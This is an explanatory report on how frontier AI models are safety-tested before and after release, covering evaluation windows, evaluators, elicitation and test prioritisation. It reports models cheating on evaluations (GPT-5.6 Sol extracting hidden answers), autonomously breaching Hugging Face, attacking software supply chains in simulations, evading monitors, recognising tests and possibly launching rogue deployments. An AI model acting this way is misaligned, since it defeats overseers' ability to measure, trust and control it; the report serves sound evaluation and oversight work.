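# Time-constrained safety evaluation of AI models before and during deployment

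## What is tested, who tests it, and when

Companies that develop large AI models test them before public release, and many also let outside organisations test them. Testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it acts against the wishes of the people it works for, and whether its safeguards work. An announced pre-deployment evaluation is a test of this kind done before public release, with the developer's agreement and at a time the developer knows. The evaluation window, the time between an evaluator's first access to the model and the date the findings are due, is often a few weeks and sometimes a few days. A spot check is a test or inspection of a model in live use, which the inspector carries out with little or no notice, usually on a sample of what the model does.

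### The model and the system around it

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text or code. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, so an outside evaluator may test a version that the public never gets. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, labelled one set of results "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" for a model that had not yet been released.

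The public uses a deployed system, which consists of a final checkpoint and its safeguards and tools. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking dangerous questions or answers with filters, and monitoring what users do. Tools let the model search the web, run programs or handle files.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Developers usually publish a system card, a report on their tests and the results, with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair states which product the staff examined in each test. This matters because a result for one may not hold for the other.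 Fable 5.1's filters apply to someone who asks it for help with a weapon, but they would not apply to someone who had stolen the weights. Like other developers, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, largely for testing.

### Who runs the tests

The developer's own staff do most of the testing. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and engaged outsiders to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Employees know the model best and can start testing during training, but they have a conflict of interest because their company wants to release the model.

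Two government institutes are prominent among the outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government bodies can draw on knowledge about real attackers that a private group would struggle to obtain.

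Independent organisations also test models. METR, a non-profit, studies what AI models can do on their own over long tasks. It accepts access and free usage from developers but no payment for its evaluations, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and SecureBio covers biology.

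In mid-2026, outside testers still needed developers' consent. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In August, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

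Evaluators' contracts reflect their dependence on developers. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Outside evaluation has scientific limits as well as contractual ones. In October 2024, Britain's AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the field was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. It considered them useful for independently checking developers' claims, identifying weak safeguards in time to fix them, and keeping governments informed.

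### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. In spring 2026, for example, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them from start to finish.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when left to choose. That September, AISI placed a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations where it could attack a software supply chain (tamper with software that others rely on) without authorisation. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

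A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections hold against someone trying to defeat them. Anthropic's staff and outside testers looked for "jailbreaks" of Fable 5.1, ways to get it to answer requests its safeguards should block, and found no evidence of one that Anthropic would rate as critical.

The right version of a model to test depends on the purpose of the test. On two of SecureBio's biology tests, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35 and 90% of the questions but scored highly on those they answered. Their raw totals would have understated their knowledge, so SecureBio corrected for refusals. Testers can avoid much of this problem by using a helpful-only version, and developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

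Capability and propensity can be hard to separate. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run on the same test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, but it judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

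Capability tests also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. The techniques AISI lists include rewriting the instructions, adjusting settings such as output randomness, fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples of the task) and bypassing its safeguards. Testers also build "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools, feeds results back to it and lets it try again.

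Testers who do too little to draw out a model's abilities risk a false negative, in which they miss a dangerous ability. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from reaching the level a determined attacker might achieve. Its later experiments supported this concern, because raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent could use during a test changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A team that refines its prompts on the same tasks it later scores will instead overstate what the model can do, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

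### From training to release and after

Testing can start during training, when a model learns first from a huge body of text and then from narrower material that shapes it into an assistant. The developers' safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set out when evaluations must happen, for instance during training, before deployment and after it.

Next, the company's employees start using the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this stage lasts weeks or months. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

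The announced evaluation normally takes place during this period of internal use, once a late checkpoint exists and the developer is planning a release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Other evaluators may receive only an earlier checkpoint. The developer then releases the model, usually with a system card that includes some of the outside evaluators' findings.

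The system keeps changing once the model is in use. A developer may add web search, increase how much text the model can take in at once, or let customers fine-tune it. Outsiders may find a better scaffold or a new way around the safeguards, which makes the system more capable or more dangerous without any change to the weights. AISI proposed testing again after changes like these. Spot checks belong to this stage, when an inspector can examine the system as it runs.

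A periodic assessment reviews a developer's models and practices at set intervals rather than at each release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. For risks from models that pursue unintended goals, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this approach much more promising than assessing a single model at release.

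### Danger before release

METR argued for evaluating models earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Car makers run crash tests before selling a car, which works because the main danger is to the buyer, and a car that stays in the factory injures few people. It said a powerful AI model is different because merely possessing it or using it internally can endanger the public.

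METR named three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Someone could steal the weights, a risk that lasts as long as the weights exist, even if the company stops using the model. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model itself, working as an agent inside the company, could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. A test run after months of internal use comes too late for any of these. METR therefore asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast what the next model will be able to do, and to put more effort into security, internal monitoring and disclosure. It still considered testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient.

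In January 2025, the argument that AI models could cause harm before external deployment rested largely on how the technology works. An incident supported it in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, acting autonomously during safety testing, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Axios reported.

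That seems too strong as a general claim. Most criminals have no access to a model until its developer releases it, so the release still matters a great deal for misuse by outsiders. Hobbhahn's point is much harder to dispute for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. METR's remedy of testing earlier would not by itself have contained the incident, which happened during a test. Chan thought earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help but would not solve the underlying problem.

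In its assessment of February and March 2026, METR concluded that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against efforts to shut it down, but expected that to change substantially within months.

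### From 2023 to 2026

Outside testing of this kind began in the first half of 2023, when ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and early versions of Anthropic's Claude, including Claude 2. The group became METR that December. The British institute, then the AI Safety Institute, had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and its American counterpart, now CAISI, formed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI the same year. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December 2024. After GPT-4 and Claude, METR lists no further evaluation in partnership with a developer until August 2024, and then eleven by September 2026. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements. By then, testing before release had become routine for the leading American developers, though not every evaluator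 took part in every release.

### How an announced evaluation and a spot check differ

Tests differ most obviously in whether the developer gets advance notice. A developer that knows the date of a test can prepare for it, in ways that help or hinder the evaluation. The model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. This can happen even when the developer had no notice of the test.

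An announced evaluation has to end within a set period, but inspectors can repeat spot checks for as long as the model is in use, even if each check is short.

Evaluators' access to a model may be black-box (only inputs and outputs), grey-box (some internal values or a means of fine-tuning), or white-box (everything inside the model). An unannounced external check will often have to rely on the access that any customer has, while an announced evaluation leaves time to arrange more.

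Finally, what evaluators can learn, and what developers can do about it, depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, evaluators must guess how people will use the model and which tools they will connect to it. After release, evaluators can examine real use, but by then people are relying on the model, and the developer can no longer deal with a fault by postponing the release.

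## How long outside evaluators get before release

Developers decide how long outside evaluators get with a model before release, because they set both the date access begins and the release date. Most of the evaluation periods whose lengths have been published since 2024 lasted between three working days and three weeks. For many models, neither the developer nor the evaluators have published how long the period was.

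### The documented windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the published lengths of pre-deployment safety tests for models released up to April 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which miclchen then spot-checked and corrected. Miclchen advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the original documents.

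Separate sources support two of the list's entries. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5 that it received access four weeks before the release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other entries up to April 2026 rest on the list's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

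Fewer figures exist for the second half of 2026. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days (METR, 2026). AISI reportedly had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In November, three outside organisations tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

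| Model and release | Evaluator | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months before release (inferred from dates) | miclchen, from the system card |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
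| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | miclchen, quoting the system card and METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
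| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen, from the system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No length given | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | No access before release | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | AISI | Tested before release, no length given | ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |
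| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | AISI, METR and Frontier Design | No length given | Help Net Security |

These windows may not be typical, as miclchen warns, because many other models went through outside testing of undisclosed length. The disclosed windows could be skewed either way, since evaluators who felt rushed have a reason to mention it and developers have a reason to publish a window that looks generous.

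Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations got access, and that British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. ITPro found no confirmed explanation for Anthropic's decision. AISI was among the testers again two months later, for the 5.2 models.

An evaluator without early access has to wait for the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute, since the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do and limits on the number of requests may keep the sample too small for reliable statistics. Any dangerous ability the evaluator finds is already available to customers.

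### Access and working time

An evaluator who receives a model seven days before its release may have less than seven days to test it, because the findings usually have to reach the developer before the launch and the evaluator may spend part of the time on other things.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 has the best-documented timeline. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Access began four weeks before release, but METR counted three weeks of evaluation. It is unclear whether METR could still use the model during the last week. For Claude Opus 4.5, the American institute CAISI had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

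Some sources may appear to disagree about the length of an evaluation only because they count days differently. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives the length of METR's work as 15 days, while METR gave it as three weeks. Fifteen working days make three weeks, so both figures could describe the same period.

The number of days is also a rough guide to effort. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so a longer window means more hours of expert work, but staffing varies a great deal in practice. Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly an independent tester, put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks. A smaller group would need far longer to do the same work.

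The time between the findings and the launch matters too. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that after outside tests, the developer can fix a problem and testers can check the fix before anyone decides on release. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release. For GPT-5, the gap between preliminary results and release was six days. That is long enough to postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but probably too short to retrain a large model and have outsiders test it again.

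Outside evaluators can keep their access after release. OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although the model came out on 13 May. Evaluators can use the extra weeks to finish an analysis, but their findings from those weeks come too late to affect the release decision.

### The 20-business-day standards

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to companies that sign it. Appendix 3.4 describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) and most evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues apply this benchmark to outside evaluators and at one point call it a requirement, but the words "appropriate" and "most" give developers more leeway than a requirement would.

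AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations by Stosz and colleagues, similarly puts the time often needed for the various stages of an evaluation at 20 business days or more when the system is substantially new. A developer could therefore argue that a modest update needs less time.

Twenty business days is four weeks, and most of the windows in the table are much shorter. METR's six days with o1-preview included five weekdays, and SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six. AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of the benchmark, and METR's ten with Opus 5.5 were half of it. METR's window for GPT-5 came closest, with 17 weekdays, counting the first and last, between receiving the first checkpoint and delivering preliminary results. If its access continued, METR would have had 20 weekdays before release day. The windows for o1-preview, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7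 Sonnet and o3 predate the Code, so they show what was customary at the time rather than a failure to comply.

The argument about modest updates has some force for Opus 4.6, which came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so evaluators could reuse much of what they had built. Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

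But a small improvement can still take a model past a threshold. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule out the need for stricter protections against risks from automated AI research, and it found that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company still ruled out the need, based mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long tasks and an internal survey. An independent opinion is more valuable when the developer relies on this kind of judgement, and outside evaluators need time to form one.

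### The American framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system for testing advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the system by the order's deadline, and that an official said talks on the next steps were under way. The government invites companies to take part in the tests, which measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

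The order envisaged government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Thirty calendar days contain roughly 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is close to the European minimum. Two days of access would still fit "up to 30 days" but fall far short of the European minimum. The American access goes to the government, and independent groups such as METR gain no time from it.

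Little else about the framework is public. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found nearly all of the substance blacked out, as described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages confirmed that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

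The government and the non-profit reached an agreement later that month. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials call the system voluntary, and Lawfare noted that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Marcus considers it regulation because he thinks its purpose is to decide which models companies may release. The published material does not establish who is right, which models the framework covers, how many days government testers have had in practice, or what result would lead officials to object to a release.

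### What fills a window

Evaluators start by connecting their test software to the new model, checking that its tools work and learning how the developer expects people to run it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex, along with updated answers to an earlier questionnaire about risk. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

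The first runs of an evaluation can reveal problems with the tests as well as the model. A task may contain a bug, or its instructions may allow an unforeseen shortcut. Evaluators have to read records of what the model did to tell whether it failed or the test was broken, then fix any broken tests and rerun them. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, for example, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. With more time, METR might have been able to fix and rerun those tasks, although a model that cheats often could well have found new shortcuts.

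Analysis can take longer than the runs themselves. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and was still correcting its published scores in March, after a better method of detecting cheating found cases the original had missed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the new method flagged 11 improper solutions by a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the agents solved 8 of the 11 properly. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but nobody could have known the effect was small without doing this work. An outside evaluator with a week of access may be unable to repeat runs this way.

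The developer's review comes near the end. METR drafted its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR then approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR informally understood that OpenAI would review only for confidential material.

When time is short, evaluators first drop work tailored to the new model. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom scaffolding or repeat failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks, existing prompt collections and basic red-teaming, which can reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of ability. The developer's review is harder to drop because the evaluator may need permission to publish. A delay early in the window is therefore likely to shorten the testing.

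These cuts can distort results in both directions. Weak elicitation makes a false negative more likely, and too few repeats can leave a false alarm uncorrected. Developers therefore also have an interest in longer windows, since a false alarm could needlessly delay a product.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research decided that it had too little time to reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

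Apollo had faced a similar deadline with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous September. It reported low rates of deception in that model but warned that the model might have recognised the tests or learned them in training. Readers could easily remember the low rates and forget the warning. Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6, and so avoided endorsing a result it did not trust.

Its decision did not stop the release, however, and the public lost an independent opinion on a model that Anthropic had found better than earlier ones at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. AISI did test Opus 4.6, in three working days. A short deadline probably does less harm when an evaluator already has tests ready than when it must first create them.

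Anthropic's staff were under pressure as well. The system card's conclusions on risk include a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

### The moving checkpoint

Developers often keep training a model while outside evaluators test it, and it may be hard to predict how the released version will differ from the tested one.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5 during training. Some did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. The same happened with Opus 4.6. For both models, Anthropic considered every snapshot's scores and often reported the highest, so that a weak result from one version would not hide a dangerous ability in another. An outside evaluator can do this only if the developer supplies several versions.

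Developers often give outside evaluators one or two checkpoints of a model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

An early version can be stronger than the released model. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. If a stronger checkpoint cannot do something dangerous, the released model probably cannot do it either. This reasoning does not work for propensities or safeguards, because late training can change how a model behaves, and a new filter can change which requests it answers, without much effect on its abilities.

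A longer testing window can widen the gap between the model evaluators test and the one that is released. If the release date is fixed, the developer has to hand over the model a month early to give evaluators 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it may change significantly in that month. Evaluators could use the early checkpoint for set-up, debugging and designing new tests, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. This would take more of the developer's time, but it would let evaluators test thoroughly without relying only on results from an early version.

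### Why windows stay short

Outside testing takes up the time of employees, who have to arrange secure access, answer technical questions and supervise the work. The employees who know the model best are likely to be busy preparing its release. A longer window also means that outsiders hold confidential information about an unreleased product for longer.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these costs with methods from other industries. A company can appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, issue accounts that expire automatically and keep records of what evaluators do. Standard terms would avoid negotiating each evaluation from scratch. Charnock and colleagues add that companies already submit to voluntary assessments, and infer that the benefits of more access might outweigh the costs. That inference is weak, because a company may value a one-week test and still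 find a four-week test too expensive.

Delay is probably the harder objection to answer. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a four-week window would have taken up more than a third of that time. Every week a finished model waits may cost its developer sales and give competitors time to catch up. Anthropic described the arrangement for testing Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

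Outside testing could instead begin before the model is finished and run during the weeks or months of internal use, so that the launch would wait only for the final checks. The main drawbacks are that the developer's staff would have more work at an earlier stage and that some early results might no longer apply by launch. Outside evaluators can propose this schedule, but the developer has to agree to it.

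More days would also leave some questions unanswered. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might show fewer signs of misbehaviour because they had learned to evade the company's monitoring. To check this, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release test does not provide. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that even a very long test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach in time, because the breach arose much earlier in development.

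In autumn 2026 two developers began trying to give outside evaluators longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and Apollo planned to place six people inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Still, four months is more than four times the European benchmark, and Apollo's team will study training and internal use as well as the models.

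## How evaluators decide which tests to run first

An evaluator with two weeks cannot test a new model thoroughly for every danger. Under published testing schemes, evaluators first run quick tests across many risks, then give most of their experts' time to the areas where the results look worrying.

### From a list of risks to a list of tests

Evaluators start by listing ways the model could cause serious harm. AISI works out "pathways to harm", such as how an ability to write code could lead to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Evaluators then design the test around the pathway. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should resemble what such a person would type, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with novices.

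In 2024 AISI gave priority to risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others were not already doing. An organisation that tests only for biological risks has made most of this choice before it receives a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the European code with the 20-day benchmark, gives developers less freedom. A company that signs it must list the risks of its own model and add a fixed set that applies to every model the chapter covers.

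Evaluators then run automated tests that take little staff time. These include question sets, which a language model marks using experts' grading notes, and "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model being tested has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. Software does the scoring, so a small team can cover many subjects. Each subject still needs its own tests, because AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking.

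A low score can be more informative than a high one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers' safety policies, recommends identifying tasks that anyone would have to be able to do to cause a given harm. A model that fails such a task even after testers have fine-tuned it and given it the best tools very likely lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may still be unable to do the other tasks the harm requires. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, partly because they do not reflect how people use models.

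Evaluators next compare the scores with those of a model they have already examined. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had already concluded that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create danger through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. METR therefore only had to determine whether the new model was a small improvement. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the existing trend. Other benchmarks and METR's own impressions were consistent with this, and METR found no important change in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. It judged the model a low-risk step.

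Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves a great deal of work, but an error in the earlier model's assessment carries over to the new model's. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 could not help make novel biological or chemical weapons. It based this partly on the model differing only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and sharing several weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out that level of ability in Mythos. If Anthropic was wrong about how much those weaknesses matter, it was probably wrong about both models.

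The comparison also has to be fair. If testers spent three weeks refining prompts for the old model and only three days on the new one, the new model could look weaker than it is. AISI considers it an open question how much effort to spend drawing out each model's abilities when time is short.

Experts come in last, because their time costs the most. In the pilot scheme AISI described in 2024, testing has three levels:

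- **Light:** automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of work by hand, including new attack strategies, a close look at individual successes and failures, and some expert red-teaming. AISI moves to this level when light tests suggest a relevant gain over the best earlier models in an area of concern.
- **Elevated:** several weeks of full expert red-teaming, and sometimes "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. AISI reserves this for large jumps in ability or worrying results at the standard level.

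The light and standard levels would take two to four weeks if AISI ran them one after the other with full reporting. Most known evaluation windows are no longer than that, leaving little or no time for elevated testing. AISI called the scheme a work in progress, and better software may have shortened the first level since 2024. Even so, an evaluator with one week would probably have to start expert work before all the automated results were available.

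A score close to a danger threshold deserves expert attention even if everyone expected it, because a small measurement error could change the conclusion. A surprisingly low score also deserves some expert attention, because a broken tool or the model's refusals may explain it.

### Cheap tests first, in companies' own policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, divides evaluations into two tiers. In the second version, published in April 2025, the first tier consists of "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would roughly indicate that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The second tier consists of "deep dives", which gather further evidence through methods such as expert red-teaming and studies by outside organisations. In June 2026, METR was still judging OpenAI's models against the thresholds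 in version 2.

OpenAI similarly combined broad and targeted testing for GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company ran its full set of safety evaluations and added targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology. It also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which could reveal problems nobody had designed a test for.

METR's template is for developers whose models are well behind the leading models. They can rely on low-cost tests as long as their model scores below a set level on general benchmarks, scores well below human experts and leading models on tests related to dangerous abilities, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Once any of these conditions fails, the developer has to begin more intensive evaluations.

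METR's template leaves the threshold scores blank but lists results for reference. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A developer using the template would set its threshold significantly below these scores. This will cause some false alarms, but a false alarm at this stage only leads to more testing. The reference scores date from 2024, and METR offers the benchmarks only as examples.

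The European Code takes a similar approach. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and broaden or deepen the assessment if the results warrant it. They must also complete a full assessment before release, whatever the lighter tests showed.

A false negative in an automated test can end an investigation. If the score is low, nobody asks an expert to look, so nobody discovers that the score was wrong. AISI lists as an open question how far results from one level of testing can stand in for results from the next. Evaluators could find out by sending a few low-scoring areas to experts anyway and counting how often the experts disagree with the automated result.

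The strongest models can get close to full marks on every quick test, which leaves evaluators no basis for choosing where to look harder. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy had reached this point and that the company was relying on impressions instead. METR has had difficulty too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. Quick tests still help to catch a sudden change in such models, but evaluators have to rely mainly on judgement to choose which expert work to do.

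### A worked example

One way to make that judgement explicit is to estimate what each hour of testing is worth. The rule below is an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

value per hour = chance of the problem × chance the test finds it × harm avoided ÷ hours

Suppose a team has 40 hours and three possible tests. Harm is in arbitrary units, and "value" in the table is the result before dividing by hours.

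| Test | Chance of the problem | Chance the test finds it | Harm avoided | Hours | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 30 | 6 | 0.2 |

Tests A and B take 25 hours and have a combined value of 11. Tests B and C take 35 hours and have a combined value of 9. Tests A and C would take 50 hours, which is more than the team has. The team therefore chooses A and B, which leaves the most serious risk untested.

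Suppose a colleague thinks the harm in test C is 1,500 rather than 1,000. The value of C rises from 6 to 9, so B and C together are worth 12, compared with 11 for A and B, and the team should drop A. C still has the lowest value per hour, at 0.3, but it is included because A and B would leave 15 hours unused. When tests cannot be split, a team has to compare whole combinations that fit the time, since choosing tests in order of value per hour can give the wrong answer.

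An increase in harm smaller than 500 would also bring C in, since any value above about 1,333 is enough. Raising the chance of the problem from 2% to 3% and leaving the harm at 1,000 would do the same. Nobody can reliably tell 2% from 3% for an event that has never happened, so the ranking depends on guesses. Writing the guesses down is still useful because colleagues can see which one decides the result and argue about it. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to estimate both probability and severity, but they accept verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", which are less precise than decimals but often closer to what people know.

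The rule also depends on somebody acting on a finding, so a team should lower its "harm avoided" estimate for any test whose results will arrive too late to use.

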